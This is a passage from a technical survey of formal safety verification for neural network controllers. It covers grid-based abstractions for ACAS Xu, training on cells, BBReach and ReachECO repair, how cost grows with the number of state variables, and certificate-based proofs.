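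They prove that the method is sound, meaning that the rounded system is safe if the search finds no path for any of the polytopes. They also claim that it is complete, meaning that repeatedly halving the rounding steps eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original. The main argument assumes that all the states in a small ball of starting states receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Because each advisory acts as an invertible matrix, the ball arrives at the collision as an ellipsoid with positive volume, and a fine enough division places a whole polytope inside it. For collisions reached only from isolated starting states, the argument relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, which could require an impractical amount of refinement.

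Completeness in this sense applies only to the rounded system. If the rounded system is safe but the original is not, the procedure will stop with a proof that does not hold for the original networks.

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the system's own aircraft and from 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. With rounding steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, the program had to check 1,267,200 cases. It usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. When Bak and Tran replayed those starting states with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

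In one of these encounters, the aircraft is moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In another, with an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder wraps from −180° to 180°, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the network's input is the cause.

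Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the speed of the system's own aircraft.

| Own speed | Result for the rounded system | Result for the original system |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 ft/s | unsafe | collisions found |
| 950–1,000 ft/s | unsafe | collision found at 964.1 ft/s, after refining the rounding |
| 1,000–1,200 ft/s | proved safe | not settled |

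The proof in the last row used steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, and covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Its practical value is small, since 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than airliners usually cruise. The one-second checks are also a weakness at such speeds, because two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 ft/s each cross the 1,000 ft width of the collision zone in 0.42 s and could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran point out that enlarging the sets could cover the time between checks, but they did not do so.

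The method is more convincing as a way to find failures. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters at equal altitude, which produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs. The ownship flew no faster than 452 ft/s in any of these collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

Verifying the rounded system is also fast. With both speeds fixed, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 s, or about two CPU-hours if all 128 processors were busy. Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier analysis of HorizontalCAS, which has smaller networks, took 227 CPU-hours with the same fixed speeds. But their analysis applies to networks without rounding and can include pilot delay and inexact turns.

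### Training with the cells in place

Rounding a finished network's inputs to cells gives it coarser information than it had during training. The alternative is to train the network on the cells from the start, so that it learns commands that suit a whole cell.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of training with refinement. The network takes as input the lower and upper ends of the current cell in each dimension, so it needs 2n inputs for a system with n state variables. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train it with few changes. After a round of training, the program builds the transition graph, and a model checker tests the requirements. If one fails, the program splits the cells where it fails and trains the network again on the finer division.

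To find the successors of a cell, the program computes the smallest and largest value of each state variable after one step. Take a mountain car with position between 0 and 0.2, velocity between 0 and 0.02 and a command of 0.001. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity, v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos 3p, lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which leaves out states that the car can reach.)

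Jin and colleagues solve this optimisation with SciPy, a general-purpose scientific library. For a non-linear plant, a numerical optimiser may stop at a local extreme, which makes the computed range too narrow. The graph could then lack an edge that the proof needs, so a strict guarantee requires bounds that are certain to enclose the true range.

Unlike the usual refinement loop, this one splits a cell only along the variables that the failed requirement mentions, which slows the growth in the number of cells. It also skips the usual test of whether a counterexample is real, because the abstract path does not identify the starting state from which to check it. Jin and colleagues accept that some splits will therefore be unnecessary. Since the network changes in every round, a cell that passed in one round may fail in the next, so the loop is not guaranteed to end.

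The experiments covered six control problems, four of them with two sizes of network. B1 and B2 are small non-linear systems that must reach a target region. Tora is a cart on a spring, which the controller steadies by rotating an arm inside the cart. Where the table lists two rewards, the first is for the smaller network and the second is for the larger one. Higher rewards are better.

| Problem | Proofs hold for | Verification time per round | Reward, trained on cells | Reward, conventional training |
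|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | all time | 6–29 s | −112, −110 | −116, −111 |
| Pendulum | all time | 1 s | −131 | −133 |
| Cart-pole | a fixed number of steps | 3,266 s | 500 | 500 |
| B1 | all time | 4–89 s | −120, −117 | −120, −118 |
| B2 | all time | 1–2 s | −29, −27 | −26, −24 |
| Tora | a fixed number of steps | 1,132–1,242 s | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The model checker confirmed all 16 combinations of network and requirement. For the conventionally trained networks, Jin and colleagues used Verisig 2.0, which bounds the network and the plant with polynomials. It confirmed eight of the 16. Six of the other eight were outside the tool's scope, so the comparison provides little evidence about those networks.

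The networks trained on cells earned less reward than the conventional ones only on B2, by about 12%. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to floating-point errors and call it almost negligible, but it seems too large for that. Despite their higher reward, the conventional B2 networks missed the target in some simulations, while the networks trained on cells never did.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, built the grid into the network itself. An extra first layer turns each state variable x, with lower limit L and bin width d, into the two ends of its bin:

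L + ⌊(x − L)/d⌋d and L + ⌊(x − L)/d⌋d + d.

Training leaves this layer fixed and adjusts only the layers after it, so existing algorithms work unchanged. Training took at most eight seconds longer with the layer than without it, and the rewards were similar.

Their verification tool, BBReach, computes the reachable states step by step from a given initial set:

1. Cut each box along the grid lines, so that every piece lies in one cell.
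2. Run the network once for each piece to get its command.
3. Enclose the states that the plant can reach from the piece under that command, both during and at the end of the control period.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes into larger ones.

Without merging, the number of boxes grows rapidly, because every box can break into several pieces at each step. Merging keeps the number small but adds states that the system cannot reach. Enclosing the plant's next states in a box also adds some, and all these extra states carry over into later steps. Unlike in a transition graph, however, the boxes do not grow to fill whole cells.

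Tian and colleagues tested seven problems with two to six state variables, using four networks for each. The requirement was to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. BBReach proved that the requirement held in all 28 cases. Polar, another tool that uses polynomial bounds, proved 24 of the 28 corresponding cases with conventional networks, and Verisig 2.0 proved 11 of the 14 to which it applies. The results show that a network with the extra layer is easier to verify, but they don't prove anything about the conventional networks on which the other tools failed.

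BBReach's speed advantage depends on the size of the network. For a cruise controller with four layers of 100 neurons, BBReach took 15 s on one processor core, compared with 677 s for Polar and 2,617 s for Verisig 2.0. For a B1 network with two layers of 20 neurons, BBReach took 43 s and Polar took 3 s. Most of BBReach's running time goes to plant calculations, so it saves little time when the network is small, and a fine grid can make it slower than Polar.

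All 28 proofs are bounded in time. BBReach computes sets only up to a chosen last step, and the requirement covers the system's behavior only until it reaches the goal.

### Training within a safe family

A single command per cell is a severe restriction, because the controller cannot respond to movement within the cell. The families of controllers that Sun and Shoukry use to label the edges of their graph allow more freedom. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions, so in each region its command has the form

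u = Kx + b.

Sun and Shoukry limit K and b to a bounded set and divide that set into families, so the graph covers all the permitted networks before training begins. The deletion search then shows which families are safe in each cell.

For the plant with next state 1.2x + u, let the controller be u = Kx, and consider two families.

| Cell | K from −0.5 to −0.3 | K from −0.3 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
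| [0, 1] | next state from 0 to 0.9 | next state from 0 to 1.1 |
| [1, 2] | next state from 0.7 to 1.8 | next state from 0.9 to 2.2 |

Only the stronger controllers keep x below 2 in the outer cell. Both families are safe in the inner cell, so the designer can choose whichever performs better there.

Sun and Shoukry then train a small network for each cell, or for each group of cells that share a family. During training, a projection step adjusts the weights to keep every affine piece of the network within the chosen family. Extra layers with fixed weights combine the small networks into one controller and select the right one for the current state. The proof guarantees that any controller trained this way is safe for all time from every cell that the deletion search keeps.

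The graph shows which families may lead to the goal, but whether the trained network reaches it depends on the training and the data. Sun and Shoukry therefore have to verify separately that it does. If it doesn't, they may need to retrain only some of the small networks.

This freedom makes the computation larger and the sets of next states wider. With n state variables and m command variables, K and b contain m(n + 1) numbers, and the program has to divide the ranges of these numbers as well as the state space. Each edge must also account for every controller in a family. If the families are too broad, the analysis may reject all of them in a cell even though some of their controllers are safe.

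### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining a controller after a failed proof can change it everywhere, including where it was already safe. Kresse and colleagues instead change the commands only in selected cells. Their method, ReachECO, is named after engineering change orders, small corrections that chip designers make to a finished circuit.

The controllers are logic circuits trained by reinforcement learning. Each circuit compares every state variable with a list of thresholds, which divide the state space into cells, and assigns each cell one command from a finite list. A repair adds a small circuit that detects the chosen cells and corrects their commands, leaving all other cells unchanged.

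The difficulty is that the faulty command may come many steps before the failure. If a car is already too close to an obstacle, even full braking won't help, and the repair has to start earlier. The states from which no available sequence of commands can keep the system safe form the losing set. The program usually does not know this set, so it starts with the unsafe states and adds others as it discovers them. It works as follows:

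1. Search forward with boxes, as BBReach does. Stop if a box can reach an unsafe state before the next reading, or if its next states touch the known part of the losing set.
2. Look for another command in that box that avoids both.
3. If there is none, go back to the preceding box and look for a command there. It must now keep the system safe for two steps, and for one more each time the program goes back.
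4. Once there is a repair for every failure, choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs work together.
5. Resume the forward search from the earliest step that the new commands affect.

A command can lead to several boxes, and the program needs a safe continuation from each. This is the two-player game used in symbolic control, but limited to a few steps and to places where the original controller fails.

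Step 4 is necessary because two repairs may require different commands in the same cell. The program passes all the safe continuations it has found to a constraint solver, which looks for a consistent choice that stays close to the original controller. If there is none, the program looks for an earlier repair. If it has gone back to the initial states and still finds no solution, it reports "unknown".

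Merging boxes can also cause a false failure. When a merged box fails, the program repeats the preceding step without merging. If the failure disappears, the program leaves the controller unchanged and stops merging at that point in later searches.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated horizon, and that the procedure ends, provided the solver always finds a consistent choice when one exists. They also prove that it finds a repair whenever the over-approximation allows one, but only if the search tries every command. Trying every command is rarely practical, so the experiments use short lists of commands.

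In the cruise-control problem, a car must not hit the car ahead, which drives at constant speed. The program starts from boxes that cover about 96% of the relevant safe region, where the cars are getting closer but full braking can still prevent a collision. Before the repair, the five trained controllers collided in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. After the repair, all five passed the inclusion test for a fixed point within 200 steps, so they are safe for all time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The problem is easier than real driving because the model allows braking at 100 m/s², roughly ten times what an ordinary car can do.

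The time for verification and repair depends heavily on how much information the program has about the losing set. The table gives average times over the five controllers for starting distances up to 30 m, with 11 possible commands.

| Knowledge of the losing set | Time |
|---|---|
| Collisions only | 163 s |
| Also states learned during the repair | 29 s |
| Part of the set computed beforehand | 11 s |
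| The exact set | 3 s |

A learned losing state saves time because the program can reject any command leading to it without exploring the steps that follow. With the exact set of losing states, the program never has to look more than one step ahead.

For starting distances of up to 100 m, the program had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which required too much computation with 11 commands. Kresse and colleagues therefore allowed only full braking as a repair. With learned losing states, the repair took 19 s and changed the command in 12.6% of states. With the exact losing set, it took 2 s and changed the command in 8.2% of states. For comparison, they retrained the same kind of controller on its failures until it passed. Retraining also required the exact losing set, took 25 s and changed the command in 97% of states.

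In the docking problem, a spacecraft must approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The proof covers more than 850 one-second steps, continuing until every computed set reached the docking point. It guarantees that the spacecraft obeys the limit until it docks, but guarantees nothing after that. ReachECO certified all three trained controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells although it had never failed in simulation. The third broke the limit in about a quarter of the simulations from the initial region, and repairing it required changes in 3,309 cells.

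Those 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the total, partly because the grid is so large. With 161 thresholds for each of four variables, it has almost 700 million cells, and the forward search computes successors only for the cells it reaches.

In the third problem, a car must drive past two obstacles to a goal. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the forward search found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, looking at most three steps ahead. The repaired controller is certified safe until the car reaches the goal, or for 100 steps if it does not arrive by then. Simulated trajectories almost never enter some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the repair prevented a rare collision there or only removed a false alarm caused by over-approximation.

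## How cost grows with the number of state variables

The docking grid has almost 700 million cells for only four state variables. A grid with n variables and N bins per variable has Nⁿ cells, so each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by N. Edges, network queries and memory grow at different rates, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the others.

### Cells, edges, queries and memory

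If the computed set of next states from a cell is a box that touches m bins in each of n dimensions, the cell has mⁿ successors, one for each combination of bins. A box 1.5 bins wide can touch three bins in each dimension, which gives up to 9 successors with two state variables, 81 with four and 729 with six.

The program bounds the network's commands with one query per cell, however many successors the cell has. If the network reads only some of the state variables, one query can cover all the cells that differ only in the other variables.

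The program needs one bit of memory per cell to mark which cells a search has reached. Listing every edge takes far more, but if the successors of each cell form a box, the program can store just the first and last bin in each dimension. This takes 2n numbers per cell instead of up to mⁿ.

The figures in the table are for 128 bins per variable and boxes that touch three bins in each dimension. The query time is based on an assumed 0.21 ms per cell, which is ReluVal's rate for the small mountain car network on one processor.

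| State variables | Cells | Edges | Query time | Reached cells, one bit each | Successor boxes | Full list of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 147,456 | 3.5 s | 2 KB | 66 KB | 295 KB |
| 4 | 268 million | 22 billion | 16 h | 34 MB | 2.1 GB | 87 GB |
| 6 | 4.4 trillion | 3.2 quadrillion | 30 years | 550 GB | 53 TB | 19 PB |

One-step error also creates a larger share of spurious edges in higher dimensions. If the true next states touch two bins in each dimension and the computed box touches three, the share of spurious edges with n state variables is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 56% for two variables and 91% for six.

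According to *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, the transition relation grows with the square of the number of cells. This happens when a disturbance of fixed size, such as wind, makes up most of the width of the box that bounds a cell's possible next states. Halving the bin width then doubles the number of bins the box touches in each dimension, so the number of cells and the number of successors per cell, m, both grow by a factor of 2ⁿ. If the box shrinks with the cell, m stays about the same and the number of edges grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

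### Thin margins

Refinement is certain to succeed once the cell width h satisfies (L + k)h ≤ e, where e is the safety margin, L the Lipschitz constant and kh the one-step error. If the region is D wide in every variable, this takes about

(D(L + k)/e)ⁿ cells.

In the earlier example with closed-loop map 0.9x, D = 4, L = 0.9, k = 0.3 and e = 0.18, so 27 cells are enough. Two independent copies of this system need 27² = 729 cells on a common grid. A single copy with a margin 27 times thinner needs 720 cells, so thinning the margin this much increases the cell count about as much as adding a second variable. With six copies, the count is 387 million, and halving the margin multiplies it by 64.

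The constant L can also rise with the number of variables. When distance means the largest difference in any variable, L is the sum of the effects of all the variables on a single next-state variable, so the grid for a strongly coupled system needs smaller cells as well as more dimensions.

A very coarse grid does not solve the problem. With six variables and ten bins per variable, 74% of the cells lie on the boundary of the region. Each of these cells has an edge to the outside cell if its computed box extends past the limit in even one variable.

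### What the experiments cost

The table collects results from the earlier sections and adds a car with five state variables from *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, where the program constructs the controller instead of checking a given network.

| Problem | Study | State variables | Size | Time | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Julian and Kochenderfer | 2 | 341,523 cells | 73 s for network queries | until the car reaches the goal |
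| VerticalCAS, March 2019 | Julian and Kochenderfer | 2, plus countdown and previous advisory | 3.65 million cells | 175 CPU-hours for network queries | for 40 s |
| VerticalCAS, December 2019 | Julian and Kochenderfer | 2, plus countdown and previous advisory | 52.5 million queries | 5.54 CPU-hours for network queries | for all time |
| Taxiing aircraft, one step at a time | Cai and colleagues | 2 | 16,384 cells | 51 h | for all time |
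| Taxiing aircraft, two steps at a time | Cai and colleagues | 2 | 16,384 cells | 3,955 h | for all time |
| Braking car at 10 Hz, three steps at a time | Cai and colleagues | 2 | 10,000 cells | 374 GPU-hours | for all time |
| Spacecraft docking | Kresse and colleagues | 4 | almost 700 million cells, most never visited | 15–65 min, with repair | until docking |
| Rounded ACAS Xu, own speed at least 1,000 ft/s | Bak and Tran | 5 | 3.7 million cases | 32 min on 128 processors | for all time, at one-second checks |
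| Five-variable car | *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* | 5 | 30.7 million pairs of cell and command | 56 h | until the car reaches the goal |

Every system in the table that was proved safe for all time by searching a graph has just two continuous state variables. ACAS Xu has five, but Bak and Tran search backward with exact polytopes, without building a graph. The networks that Jin and colleagues trained on cells fit the same pattern, since the proofs for cart-pole and Tora, which have four variables each, cover only a fixed number of steps. Part of the reason is the choice of tasks, some of which, such as docking, have a natural end, unlike taxiing.

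Running time depends at least as much on the work per cell as on the number of cells. The taxiing analysis takes 11 s per cell because it has to bound the output of a controller joined to an image generator. The docking analysis doesn't need this step because the docking controller issues a single command for each cell.

### Why image size matters less

The braking car's camera image has 1,024 pixels, eight times as many as the taxiing aircraft's, but the car's grid has fewer cells. The grid covers only the physical state. Pixels are intermediate values inside the combined network, between the generator and the controller, so they need no bins.

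They still add neurons, which increases the time per query, especially for an exact solver. The time also depends on the type of network. The transformer version of the braking controller took 21 times as long as the ordinary one on the same 10,000 cells. A verifier that splits boxes may also have to split along the generator's extra inputs.

This works only if the state and a few other numbers determine the image. If a second vehicle can drive into view, either its position and speed must become state variables or the analysis must account for it being anywhere at every step.

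### Searching only part of the grid

A forward search needs to compute edges only for the cells it reaches. If the reachable states span a tenth of the range of each of four variables, the search reaches one cell in 10,000, or about 27,000 of the 268 million. It must process at least the cells that contain initial states. In the taxiing experiment, the search starts from about 30% of the grid, although it settles on less than 3%.

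Kresse and colleagues report that no entry in a 2025 competition for neural control systems certified the docking benchmark's full initial region for the required 40 steps. With their search, they certified a larger region all the way to docking, which took more than 850 steps. But their controllers are much easier to analyse than the competition's network, so the result doesn't show that the search would have certified that network. They still name higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge.

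Searching backward from the unsafe set saves work when that set is small. In ACAS Xu, the collision zone covers only 0.007% of the area within the system's range. Backward search saves little on a transition graph, though, because the program must still compute every edge first. Bak and Tran's search avoids that step, but it may never end, and it works only for a plant whose motion a program can run backward. Backward search also saves little if the unsafe set includes everything outside the region, because it then starts along the whole boundary.

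### Removing variables

Two aircraft moving in two dimensions have eight state variables, since each has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. If only their relative motion matters, one can put the origin at one aircraft and rotate the axes so that the other flies east. This removes two position coordinates and one heading, leaving the five variables that Bak and Tran use. At 128 bins per variable, removing these three variables cuts the number of cells by a factor of about two million.

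This requires that neither the plant nor the controller depend on the removed variables. If there were a mountain, a restricted zone or wind that varies from place to place, the absolute position would have to be included in the state again.

Mirror symmetry saves less, because each mirror symmetry removes at most half the cells. The taxiing aircraft's equations of motion are symmetric about the centreline, but its camera is on the right wing, so the images from the two sides are not mirror images and a program can't reuse one side's results on the other. A designer could restore the symmetry by using the network on one side only and mirroring its commands on the other, but this would also require a mirrored camera image.

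### Splitting the system into parts

Suppose a system has two parts, with states y and z, and let Y and Z be sets of possible values for y and z. Suppose also that if y is in Y, it stays there for one more step whatever value z takes in Z, and that if z is in Z, it stays there for one more step whatever value y takes in Y. By induction, a loop that starts with y in Y and z in Z keeps both there forever.

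A program can therefore search a separate graph for each part and treat the other part as a disturbance. Dividing six variables into two groups of three reduces the number of cells from 4.4 trillion to 2 × 128³, or about 4.2 million. The six independent copies of the earlier example need 6 × 27 = 162 cells instead of 387 million.

The split loses the connection between the parts, and even a very stable system can depend on it. Take

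y′ = 0.8y + 0.3z and z′ = 0.8z − 0.3y.

Each step brings the state about 15% closer to the origin, so a fine enough grid over both variables proves safety. An analysis that splits the system and confines y and z to separate intervals fails, however small its cells are. The first equation requires the interval for y to be at least 1.5 times as wide as the one for z, while the second requires the interval for z to be at least 1.5 times as wide as the one for y. No two intervals of positive width satisfy both.

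A neural controller makes splitting the system harder. If one network takes all six variables as input, the command for the first part also depends on the state of the second. The program then has to bound the network's output over one small cell for y and the whole of Z, and the bounds may be too loose to be useful.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor can handle thousands of cells at a time, which reduces the time per cell but not the number of cells. At 128 bins per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by 128, so even a 10,000-fold speed-up does not offset the addition of two variables.

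Fast parallel code may also be less precise. Kresse and colleagues compute the next states on a graphics processor with interval arithmetic and merge all the boxes in a cell into a single bounding box. They describe these bounds as relatively coarse and specific to each benchmark. Tighter bounds would take longer to compute for each cell but might allow larger cells.

### Storing the transitions in a neural network

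*Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* aims to reduce memory use. The method first lists every transition on disk. It then trains a small network that takes a cell and a command and returns the centre and radius of the box of successors. Because the list covers every possible input, the method can measure the network's largest error over all of them and add it to every radius. The enlarged boxes contain all the original transitions, so the graph represented by the network still over-approximates the listed one.

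A second version predicts the first and last bin of the box in each dimension. If the prediction misses a successor for a pair of cell and command, the program stores the correct transitions for that pair in a separate table. The figures below are for the five-variable car.

| Storage | Memory | Extra forward edges | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of transitions | 364 GB | none | – |
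| Networks that predict centre and radius | 0.5 MB | 53% | 50 h |
| Networks that predict bins, with exceptions | 33 MB | 0.003% | 57 h |

The full list did not fit into the computer's 100 GB of memory, but either pair of networks (one for successors and one for predecessors) fits easily. Across all six test problems, the first version added 42% to 71% more forward edges, because a single large error enlarges every box. The second version corrects only the boxes that are wrong, about 1,000 of the 30.7 million pairs for this car.

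Most of the 750,000-fold saving in the first version comes from using a full list of edges as the baseline. The method assumes that the successors form a box, so ten one-byte bin numbers per pair would describe them exactly. Storing boxes for both successors and predecessors would take about 0.6 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The networks take about 1,300 times less space than these boxes would.

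The networks also do not save time, because the program must compute and list every transition before training them. If a formula for the plant is available, a program can often recompute the transitions when it needs them. The networks are more useful when the transitions come from recorded or simulated trajectories, as they do in these experiments. The abstraction is then correct only with a stated statistical confidence, and this limitation also applies to the networks.

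The same idea compresses the finished controller. For the five-variable car, on a finer grid, a network with a table of exceptions takes 1.5 MB instead of 47 GB. The network alone outputs an invalid command in 0.45% of the cells, and the table corrects those commands. The VerticalCAS networks had no such table, so their disagreements with the original advisories remained.

### Proofs without a transition graph

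Abate calls scalability the main difficulty with finite abstractions because current algorithms either take a long time to build a small abstraction or quickly build a very large one. He argues that certificates, which avoid the abstraction, may reduce this problem. For six or more tightly coupled variables, the counts above support his objection to a full grid. Whether certificates do better depends on how much computation it takes to find and check them.

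*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) checks whether a given set of states is invariant. In the paper's example, a network steers an object in a plane by outputting a movement (a, b), which changes the position from (x, y) to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The candidate set is the rectangle with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. This rectangle contains all the initial states and lies inside the safe region, so proving safety only requires showing that no step takes the object out of it.

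1. Take the whole rectangle as the first box.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose the network's outputs over the box.
3. Use Z3, a solver for logical formulas, to check whether every next state lies in the rectangle. If so, the box is finished.
4. If every next state lies outside the rectangle, report that the rectangle is not invariant.
5. Otherwise, halve the box along each dimension and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the pieces.

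The program does not need to determine which box the object enters next, so it computes no edges and has no multi-step error. Zhou and Tripakis tested 18 networks with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons, half of them with an uncertain step length. The method proved that the rectangle is invariant for 17 networks and disproved it for the other, taking 0.4 to 5.2 s per network. Z3 took more than an hour on each of the larger networks when given the network and the plant as one formula.

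The method divides the state space into boxes, splitting them only where the network's bounds are too loose. The hardest proof ended with 307 boxes. With n state variables, each split creates 2ⁿ pieces, or 64 for six variables, unless the program splits along one variable at a time. Every test had two state variables, so the experiments don't show how the method scales with dimension.

The user also has to supply the rectangle, and Zhou and Tripakis leave finding it automatically to future work. The deletion search on the graph needs no guessed rectangle, because it finds the largest safe closed set that the cells allow. The choice of rectangle matters in the refuted case, where some states leave the rectangle but the loop may still be safe from its initial states, and another invariant set might prove it.

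*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are safe in each state. Someone must first use a theorem prover to show that the plant stays safe for all time under any controller that satisfies the rule. A verifier then checks that the network satisfies it at every state in the envelope's invariant set. This check doesn't involve the plant's motion. The resulting guarantee also covers the time between readings.

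Researchers applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 neurons each, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, using an envelope from earlier research. Three inputs varied: the altitude difference, the climb rate and the time to the loss of horizontal separation. Two networks passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and the program took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list all the regions with unsafe advisories. In one such region, the network reverses an advisory to climb, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later.

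The check covers every state in the envelope's invariant set, including states that encounters starting far away may never reach. A network can therefore fail the check and still pass a forward search from the initial cells. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs use such a search, so they do not conflict with the six failures. The networks and pilot models may also differ.

The worst-case running time is of order

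2^(M + K + 2^I),

where M is the number of basic conditions in the rule, K the number of neurons and I the number of network inputs. The dependence on the inputs is doubly exponential, worse than the growth of a grid, though Teuber and colleagues report that typical cases are much faster.

Kresse and colleagues used the same verifier in one of their comparisons on cruise control. Given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, a loop that alternated the verifier with retraining took 1,760 s on average, while their own repair method took 2 s. The comparison is rough because the loop had to handle ReLU networks instead of circuits and its time includes retraining.

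A program can also learn a certificate from data instead of relying on a hand-made invariant or envelope, but it still has to verify the certificate at every state. Teuber and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024 and found that verification for continuous-time systems had not gone beyond simple linear controllers. They also found no infinite-time proof in a comparable setting for a network with more than 30 neurons. By contrast, the VerticalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe for all time using cells in December 2019 had more than 100 neurons each.
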